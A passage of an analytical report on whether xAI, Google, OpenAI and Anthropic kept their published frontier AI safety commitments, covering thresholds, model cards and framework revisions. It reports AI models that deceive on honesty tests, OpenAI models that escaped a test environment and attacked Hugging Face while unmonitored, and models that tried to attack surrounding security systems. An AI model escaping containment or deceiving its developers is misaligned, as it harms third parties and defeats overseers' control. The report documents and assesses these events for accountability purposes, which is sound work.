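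xAI could have found a better defence in its own opening paragraph. There, xAI (2025) describes the thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize", which suggests that none of them was binding. That reading would rescue the company from a breach at the cost of the whole framework.

The next test, of Grok 4.1, had a closer result. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, covers two versions, one that reasons before answering and one that responds directly. Accounts disagree about what the reasoning version's score of 49% measures. Gallagher calls it an "honesty rate", which would mean that the model was honest less than half the time. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports the card's figures as deception rates, 49% for the reasoning version and 46% for the other, up from 43% for Grok 4. The second reading fits both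 xAI's rule, which limits dishonesty, and Gallagher's own remark that the score was just below the threshold, so Grok 4.1 complied by one percentage point.

A margin that thin is weak evidence even of compliance. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance would typically move a score near 50% by about 1.6 points, so a repeat run could easily have put the model over the limit. The decline in honesty is also worrying, because the limit was loose enough for xAI to release a model less honest than its predecessor and still comply.

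Later model cards made the limit harder to track. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported results on "a modified version" of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called MASK-Rectified, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a note that the company had corrected its MASK results five days after publishing the card. Fixing errors in a test is good practice, but a 50% limit has no stable meaning if the company bound by it can change the questions. A forecasting question about such a limit should specify the version of the test and who runs it.

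On December 31, 2025, the day before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, xAI (2025) also replaced its framework with the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. In the June 30, 2026 version, xAI (2026) wrote that it would "expect significant changes" as its models became more capable.

xAI's statements about its own compliance were not much help. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 indicator, less than three months after releasing the coding model, the company reported that it had substantially implemented its framework, meaning that most of the policies in it were fully in operation. xAI did not answer the institute's next survey. The 2026 index found that no procedure connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

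### Google's late card and its Deep Think update

Google easily met the Seoul deadline because it had published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. The disputes have been about what Google disclosed when it released particular models.

The first concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public as "experimental" on March 25, 2025. About three weeks later, Google published a brief model card, a document that describes what a model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. It added detail to the card later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them and that outside experts had tested the model.

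The parliamentarians were right about the purpose of the commitments. A safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model, and the Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases. Their argument from the wording is weaker. The text requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model and to report publicly on its abilities and limits, but it doesn't specify that the report must appear on the day of release. Publishing the card late also doesn't show that Google tested the model late. Google therefore kept the commitment when it published the card, unless the report was due at release, in which case it kept the commitment late. Adding a phrase such as "no later than the day of release" would have made the deadline clear.

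The second dispute was about Google's own framework, which commits it to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed that the model "was safe to launch". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that the public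 had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

That inference is plausible but unconfirmed, and the case against Google's first answer doesn't depend on it. The framework's trigger is a change in performance, regardless of the underlying model. A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase, although Google could argue that puzzle scores are weak evidence of skill with weapons or hacking. Google's second answer is stronger, because if it ran new evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its commitment to evaluate without showing the results. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, so this is a poor case to score as either a kept or a broken promise.

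### How Google's framework changed

Google revised the framework in February 2025 and again that September, as version 3.0. By then its capability thresholds covered misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google had also added harmful manipulation to the kinds of misuse it tracked. The framework had become stronger, judged by the dangers it covered.

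Some readers think Google has weakened its promise to stop. The first version said that if a model reached an alert level before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or take extra measures to keep the model from becoming dangerous without those safeguards. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that Google had since effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. The reviewers also complained that for all the leading developers, including OpenAI, strict application is "not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

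METR's survey, however, counts version 3.0 among the frameworks with conditions for halting both release and development. The two findings are compatible, because a framework can describe when a company would stop and still let it continue if its rivals do. That exception matters more to a forecaster, because Google's rivals are likely to be releasing comparable models just when a pause would be expensive, so the exception would be available when Google most wanted it. The index also found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a release without top executives' agreement.

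A forecast that Google would "maintain or strengthen" its framework would have been almost impossible to resolve. Google expanded the list of risks the framework covers and kept an earlier statement that it would "aim to share" information with governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated danger, but its promise to stop arguably became weaker. Separate questions about the framework's scope and its stopping conditions would have had clearer answers.

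### What the deadline achieved

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. In February 2025, five more companies published theirs and xAI released a draft. This timing is good evidence that the deadline mattered. Some of these companies might have written frameworks eventually, since European officials planned to ask for them in a code of practice they were already drafting, but so many were unlikely to finish within the same few weeks without a deadline.

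The deadline worked because a small team could write a framework in a few months, and a company that arrived in Paris without one risked embarrassment in front of the governments that had announced its promise. Even so, eight of the twenty signatories let the promise lapse, and they seem to have faced few consequences.

Unlike publishing a framework, following one could mean delaying a product, and outsiders usually had to rely on the company's word that it had done so. The first known test of xAI's finished framework came within about a week, and the company released the model anyway. Google's Deep Think update led to a dispute over which evaluations counted. Two cases, both chosen because they caused controversy, can't provide a base rate for following frameworks, and the 60% rate for publishing them can't be used instead.

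Publishing commitments made some breaches visible. xAI could be accused of exceeding its limit on dishonesty only because it had written down a number and then reported a score above it. This creates a bad incentive, because a company with vague thresholds is much harder to catch. xAI's framework was among the weakest by most accounts, yet xAI's violation was the clearest, while several better-regarded companies had written nothing precise enough to violate. A forecaster who counts only documented breaches will therefore tend to underrate the companies that made checkable promises and overrate those that did not.

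## OpenAI: the computing-power pledge and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's best-known early promise, like xAI's limit on dishonesty, contained a number, but the company never published the figures needed to check it. On July 5, 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment research, would lead the team.

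### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it had secured or how much the team received. The announcement also left unclear whether "secured" covered only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those it had ordered for later years. OpenAI said it would spread the computing power over four years but gave no schedule.

Suppose the 2023 total was 100 million chip-hours, so the team was due 20 million. OpenAI could have provided 5 million a year, or 1 million in the first year and most of the rest in the last. Under the second plan, nobody could have proved a shortfall before July 2027. The words "to date" also fixed the amount, so if OpenAI had ten times as much computing power by 2026, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only 2% of the new total.

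In May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The company said it was integrating the work into its wider research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

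When US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, the company replied that it had always meant the computing power for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which OpenAI promised the power to the new effort and described the team's work as additional to its existing safety work. The reply looks like a reinterpretation. It made the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI could now count work it would have done anyway, such as training its products to refuse dangerous requests.

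A forecasting question about computing power for the Superalignment team would have resolved no in May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the team, but a question about computing power for safety work in general would still be open, and only OpenAI could answer it.

### Two versions of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on December 18, 2023, and replaced it on April 15, 2025. Both versions define a "High" and a "Critical" level of danger for each kind of risk they track. In the 2025 version, for example, a model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

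The table compares the main provisions of OpenAI (2023) with those of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The last column shows whether OpenAI listed each change at the end of the new version.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In OpenAI's list of changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a High model | Only if safeguards bring its risk score down to medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes, as a clarification |
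| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards bring its score down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Only in general terms |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked | Yes |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions | Yes, as a clarification |
| Tests of fine-tuned models | Test versions trained for particular kinds of misuse | Fine-tune "if the weights will be released" | No |
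| Retesting after a large increase in training | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles | No such trigger | No |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the evaluations | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | No |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Lower priority | Yes |

The rule for models rated High changed the most. In 2023, OpenAI planned to score every model twice, before and after adding safeguards, and to release only those whose second score was Medium or lower. The 2025 framework replaced the second score with a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. It defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

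OpenAI called the old method "flawed", and the criticism was reasonable. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a hacking test, but a clever prompt may bring the ability back, so a low second score can be falsely reassuring. The score can also miss safeguards that work. If OpenAI gives a model only to customers whose identity it has checked, it reduces the danger without making the model less capable.

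The new version calls for a report on how harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as stronger requirements and clearer guidance.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* largely accepted the claim about clarity. It judged the new version "clearly better but underspecified" and welcomed its attention to the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But it complained that the sections on safeguards included almost nothing about how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This is the main drawback of the change for anyone trying to predict OpenAI's behavior. "Medium" at least had a written definition, but OpenAI's leaders decide what "sufficiently minimize" means. Under both versions, they make the final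 decision after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can overrule them.

The 2023 version required safeguards by the time a model reached the Critical level, and "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless told to. Work to make the model safer could continue in any case.

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" suitable safeguards, with no exception for safety work. That sounds stricter, but specifying the safeguards is enough to end the halt, and the text doesn't require OpenAI to publish them. The appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

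### Persuasion and the competitor clause

The 2023 version tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs. At the Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It planned to rely instead on other measures, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

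Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that many problems of persuasion need a society-wide response, but not that this excused OpenAI. The company's 2023 text supports him, since it called a Critical persuader "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds like a severe risk. Still, OpenAI announced the removal and gave reasons, so this was an open revision.

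The 2025 version also added a clause about competitors. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are fairly demanding, and outsiders would learn from the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had used the clause. However, OpenAI's list of changes introduces the clause with the words "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the 2023 version had no such exception to clarify. Readers of the list could see that something about rivals had changed, but not that OpenAI had weakened a promise.

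### What the list of changes left out

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, was right about the list. In 2023, OpenAI said it would test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse and stripped of safeguards, to find out the worst they could do. The 2025 version mentions such fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. The nearest entry in the list says the company will consider "a range of techniques".

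The new rule is defensible because a customer who reaches a model only through OpenAI's service can't retrain it freely, and the framework can require a new assessment when OpenAI starts to offer fine-tuning. But a thief who stole the weights could retrain the model freely, so the old tests covered a real danger. Whether or not the change was justified, it was a quiet revision, because readers had to find it for themselves.

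OpenAI also left out that it had dropped its rule on retesting and weakened its promise of outside checks. The old promise of audits was loose, since the Safety Advisory Group decided how often they took place, but it committed OpenAI to having auditors review the evaluations. OpenAI now promises outside testing only when it decides that such testing is warranted and feasible.

At least one change missing from OpenAI's list made the framework stricter. The 2023 definition of a Critical cyber model included one that could attack flaws "across all software projects", an almost impossible standard. The 2025 version requires only "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model reaches the threshold sooner. OpenAI therefore did not omit only changes that weakened the framework, but its list is still a poor substitute for comparing the documents.

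The 2025 version also no longer mentions the dedicated Preparedness team. The 2023 version gave that team the day-to-day work and required it to report monthly to the company's leaders and board. The omission became relevant in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July and split its work among existing teams.

OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team. It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides describe roughly the same arrangement but disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. Disbanding the team would have broken a commitment under the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework, but not under the 2025 version.

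### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI has repeatedly applied the 2025 rule for High models. By early 2026, it was treating its recent models as High in biology and releasing them with a standard set of safeguards. The first major dispute arose when a model reached High in cybersecurity, the only category in which that level requires safeguards against misalignment.

The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI was more cautious in its safety report, where it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as High anyway, "activating the associated safeguards".

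The framework lists three such safeguards for a model rated High for cyber capability. OpenAI must secure the model against theft, add protections against misuse before releasing it to the public, and add protections against misalignment before using it on a large scale inside the company. The third safeguard is meant to stop a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do.

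The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the third safeguard in place. It argued that the company had therefore broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction (Fortune, 2026).

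The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column explaining the risk, but the neighboring column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework lets OpenAI meet the misalignment requirement by showing, with test results, that a model isn't able to act on its own. Under that provision the requirement still applies and OpenAI has to produce evidence, whereas on OpenAI's reading the requirement disappears if the company concludes that the model lacks autonomy.

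The text therefore favors the Midas Project. But the disputed line is about large-scale use inside OpenAI, and outsiders could not see how widely the staff used the model or how closely the company monitored it, so this case is less clear than that of xAI's coding model.

Gallagher classifies the episode as evading the rules. In this report it counts as a reinterpretation, because OpenAI did not change the rule's wording and explained its reading in the safety report for the model that the reading exempted. A company that believes its rule is ambiguous can clarify it before a model triggers it, and OpenAI had almost ten months to do so.

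The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any if-then commitment has this weakness, because a company that misjudges whether the condition has been met may never take the promised action, even if it fully intends to keep its word.

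### Astra, from warning to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

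OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed larger pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company had also started to require closer monitoring of its most capable models, which used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work itself used. (On OpenAI's later reading of the 2023 pledge, this could count toward the promised fifth.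 On the original wording it would be much harder to count.)

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, and linked this pause to the framework's rule for Critical models. The dates make that link doubtful. If two full weeks had passed by August 18, the pause began no later than August 4, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its systems more secure.

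The two-week pause was probably a response to an accident, and OpenAI might have paused without any framework. The August 7 restrictions are better evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI's conduct, because the company announced them the day after it reached its conclusion and gave the Critical threshold as the reason.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

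OpenAI supported that judgement with test results. In tests designed to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

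These are large improvements, but 8.5% of the forbidden requests still got past the model itself, and a determined attacker can keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI also relied on filters and monitoring outside the model, so the overall risk was lower than that figure suggests, though it is hard to tell how much lower from the numbers in the post.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after its first warning. Organizations in an access program called Daybreak got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt everyone else's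 legitimate work.

This was still a wide release. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company called Astra the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed".

### The missing rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements, though it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). When it designated Astra as Critical on September 1, it still cited thresholds from the 2025 version.

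OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. On September 28, it published early guidelines. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a full, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

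No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI has continued to describe its methods in separate posts, including *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. Such posts make it harder to tell which statements are rules and which describe current practices that the company could drop without revising the framework.

If the guidelines do become rules, the framework will be stricter in at least one respect. The 2025 version requires safeguards against severe harm during development only for Critical models, while the guidelines would apply to every major reinforcement-learning run. But a rewrite could also remove the instruction to halt, so a question about whether OpenAI will "strengthen" its framework would have the same problem as one about Google's. A better question is whether the next version will still require OpenAI to halt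 development of a Critical model until safeguards are ready.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise on Astra?

The answer depends on the version and on the rule.

| Rule | Under the 2023 version | Under the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a Critical model | Probably kept late, if the rule applied | Probably kept |
| Releasing the model | No clear answer | Kept, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Updating the framework before a model reaches Critical | No such statement | Unmet, though OpenAI had only said it expected to |

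Astra may not have met the 2023 definition of Critical. OpenAI's published examples were a browser and an operating system, which is far from "all software projects". The definition's second test was whether a model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not clearly show that Astra could do this.

If Astra did qualify, OpenAI kept its promise late, because the safeguards should have been ready by the time Astra reached that level. OpenAI was still putting them in place on August 7, and it published its main evidence of Astra's alignment on September 1.

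The old release rule is harder to apply. It allowed OpenAI to release Astra only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium. A medium-risk model could help hackers work faster, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks, but could not carry out advanced attacks by itself. The version of Astra with the strongest cyber abilities was well above that level, but under the 2023 text, limiting a model to trusted users might count as an effective safeguard.

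For the version on general release, the answer depends on how often attackers could get past the refusals, filters and monitoring. OpenAI no longer uses the medium level, so it had no reason to answer the question in those terms. Anyone resolving it would need much more evidence than the company published before the release.

The case that OpenAI kept its commitment is stronger under the 2025 version of the framework. The company slowed its work, set new security requirements and held back its largest run until they were in place. A strict reader could object that the framework says "halt", yet smaller-scale work on Astra continued throughout August, while OpenAI had still not published a standard for Critical safeguards.

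But the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if only internally, and the company described at least some of them in its August 7 announcement. It did not formally designate Astra as Critical until September 1, when it declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly had a Critical model and inadequate safeguards at the same time. Because the company chose when to make the designation, it could partly control whether the rule applied.

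These differences would greatly affect a forecaster's score. Someone who gave a 0.7 chance in 2025 that OpenAI would follow its rule for developing Critical models would have a Brier score of 0.09 if an arbiter accepted the company's reading and 0.49 if the arbiter took "halt" literally. A better question would be about something visible, such as whether OpenAI would announce a pause of at least two weeks in training a model it had already designated as Critical. The public record up to Astra's release contains no such announcement.

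Even so, Astra is evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay and expense when a model gets close to a threshold. The company disclosed the problem before it had to release anything, and it did not invoke its competitor clause in its announcements about the model. But OpenAI still released Astra within a month of the first warning, and such a short delay is not evidence that the company would hold back a major model for a year.

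Later in September, OpenAI may have scrapped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. If safety was the main reason, this would be stronger evidence of restraint than a delay of a few weeks, because dropping a model is a bigger sacrifice. It would be evidence about the framework only if one of its rules had led to the decision.

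## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its safety framework more often than OpenAI and has kept a fuller record of the changes. It published the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued eight more versions by July 2026. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the policy's best-known promise, to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic nevertheless delayed training its next model that November.

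### Safety levels and the promise to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The levels were modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | Models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No serious risk, such as a chess program | None in particular |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more help to an attacker than a search engine | Basic security and training to refuse harmful requests |
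| ASL-3 | A much higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously | Strong protection against theft of the weights, and defenses against misuse that hold up against expert attackers |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic left the upper levels undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need, but it promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. According to GovAI's summary, the central promise was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

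Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) describes the safeguards the company was planning for ASL-3 in October 2024. Fast filters would check users' requests and the model's answers, slower ones would look for misuse afterwards, and the security team would plant fake model weights to catch intruders. Anthropic was not bound to use these measures, but it had to meet the ASL-3 standards before releasing a model that required them.

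The same page lists four ways Anthropic fell short during the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed some test tasks without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, which is believable, and few companies publish such a list. But it solved two of the four problems by loosening the rules. The next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

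### How the text changed

The table draws on the changelog Anthropic attached to version 3.4 (the latest), the update page, and GovAI's comparison of the old and new policies.

| Version | Weaker | Stronger or clearer | Did Anthropic flag the weakening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests; no fixed margin; an early threshold for autonomy no longer triggers ASL-3; wider competitor clause | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards | Yes, except for the competitor clause |
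| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | In the changelog, but not on the update page |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Nothing | Yes, as "minor" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral pause; strongest security becomes a recommendation; lower AI research threshold and nuclear risks removed | Safety roadmap, Risk Reports, some outside review | The main change, but not the removals |
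| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold takes the more demanding of two readings | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Yes, mostly as clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Not applicable |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: new wording for the threshold on novel weapons | Revised rules for updates on single models | Announced the change, not its direction |
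| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Yes, with reasons |

The clearest quiet revision in version 2.0 is the wider competitor clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Competition among AI companies makes this situation far more likely than the original emergency, but Anthropic did not mention the change in the changelog or on the update page.

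Anthropic's record is otherwise better than OpenAI's. Its current policy commits Anthropic to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences, so a quiet revision would now break the policy. Readers still have to compare some versions themselves. By May 2026 the update page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which made the most important changes.

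### Two changes in the spring of 2025

Anthropic had promised to define the next level's tests in advance so that it would not build models at one level before it knew how to recognize the next. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated March 31, 2025, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" this commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally group into levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

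The explanation is reasonable, since a model may be far more advanced in chemistry than in AI research. But a company can reconsider a list without having any new tests ready. Version 2.1 named some abilities that would require more than ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic partly kept its promise. But as GovAI notes, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

On the update page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and listed the duty to reconsider thresholds as something it had adopted, without saying what that duty replaced. Anyone who read only that page would have thought the policy had gained a commitment. Anthropic stated the loss plainly in the changelog, so this narrowly counts as an open revision.

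Weeks later, on May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Under the old promise, the tests for ASL-4 should have been ready by then.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard even closer to that date. Until May 14, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a capable foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the standard first applied, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect the weights from a skilled employee who decided to steal them.

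Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out. Anthropic may be right about which is more likely, but a company can't take back stolen weights the way it can fix a jailbreak.

The timing suggests that Anthropic might have failed to meet the broader standard on May 22. The company has not said so, and outsiders cannot check. The revision was open, because Anthropic announced the change, described it accurately and gave reasons, but "minor" understates the change. A forecasting question about whether Anthropic would meet "the ASL-3 security standard" might have resolved yes under version 2.2 and no under version 2.1.

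Even so, the release of Opus 4 is the best evidence that the policy influenced what Anthropic did. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop more accurate filters for dangerous requests about weapons.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of the company's models. Anthropic does not mention the dispute in its stated reasons for the rewrite.

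The new policy still required the ASL-3 protections, regardless of what rivals did. It turned more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop even state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic replaced the pause with a roadmap, regular reports, limited outside review and rules about competitors.

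The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. One goal was to match or beat the combined results of its bug bounty participants in finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after setting it with only "moderate confidence". It had met two others by April. Anthropic chose these goals and judged the results itself, so the three successes don't show much about how it would treat a promise to stop.

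Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each time, it must state whether its models have crossed any of the policy's thresholds, whether its safeguards match its own recommendations for the industry, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous too, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, divides its main argument about misaligned models into eight claims that critics can challenge one at a time, which is more than most frameworks offer.

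The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report almost in full, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since version 3.2, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time.

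An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone.
- **All close rivals are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match their precautions and delay until it can.
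- **One rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

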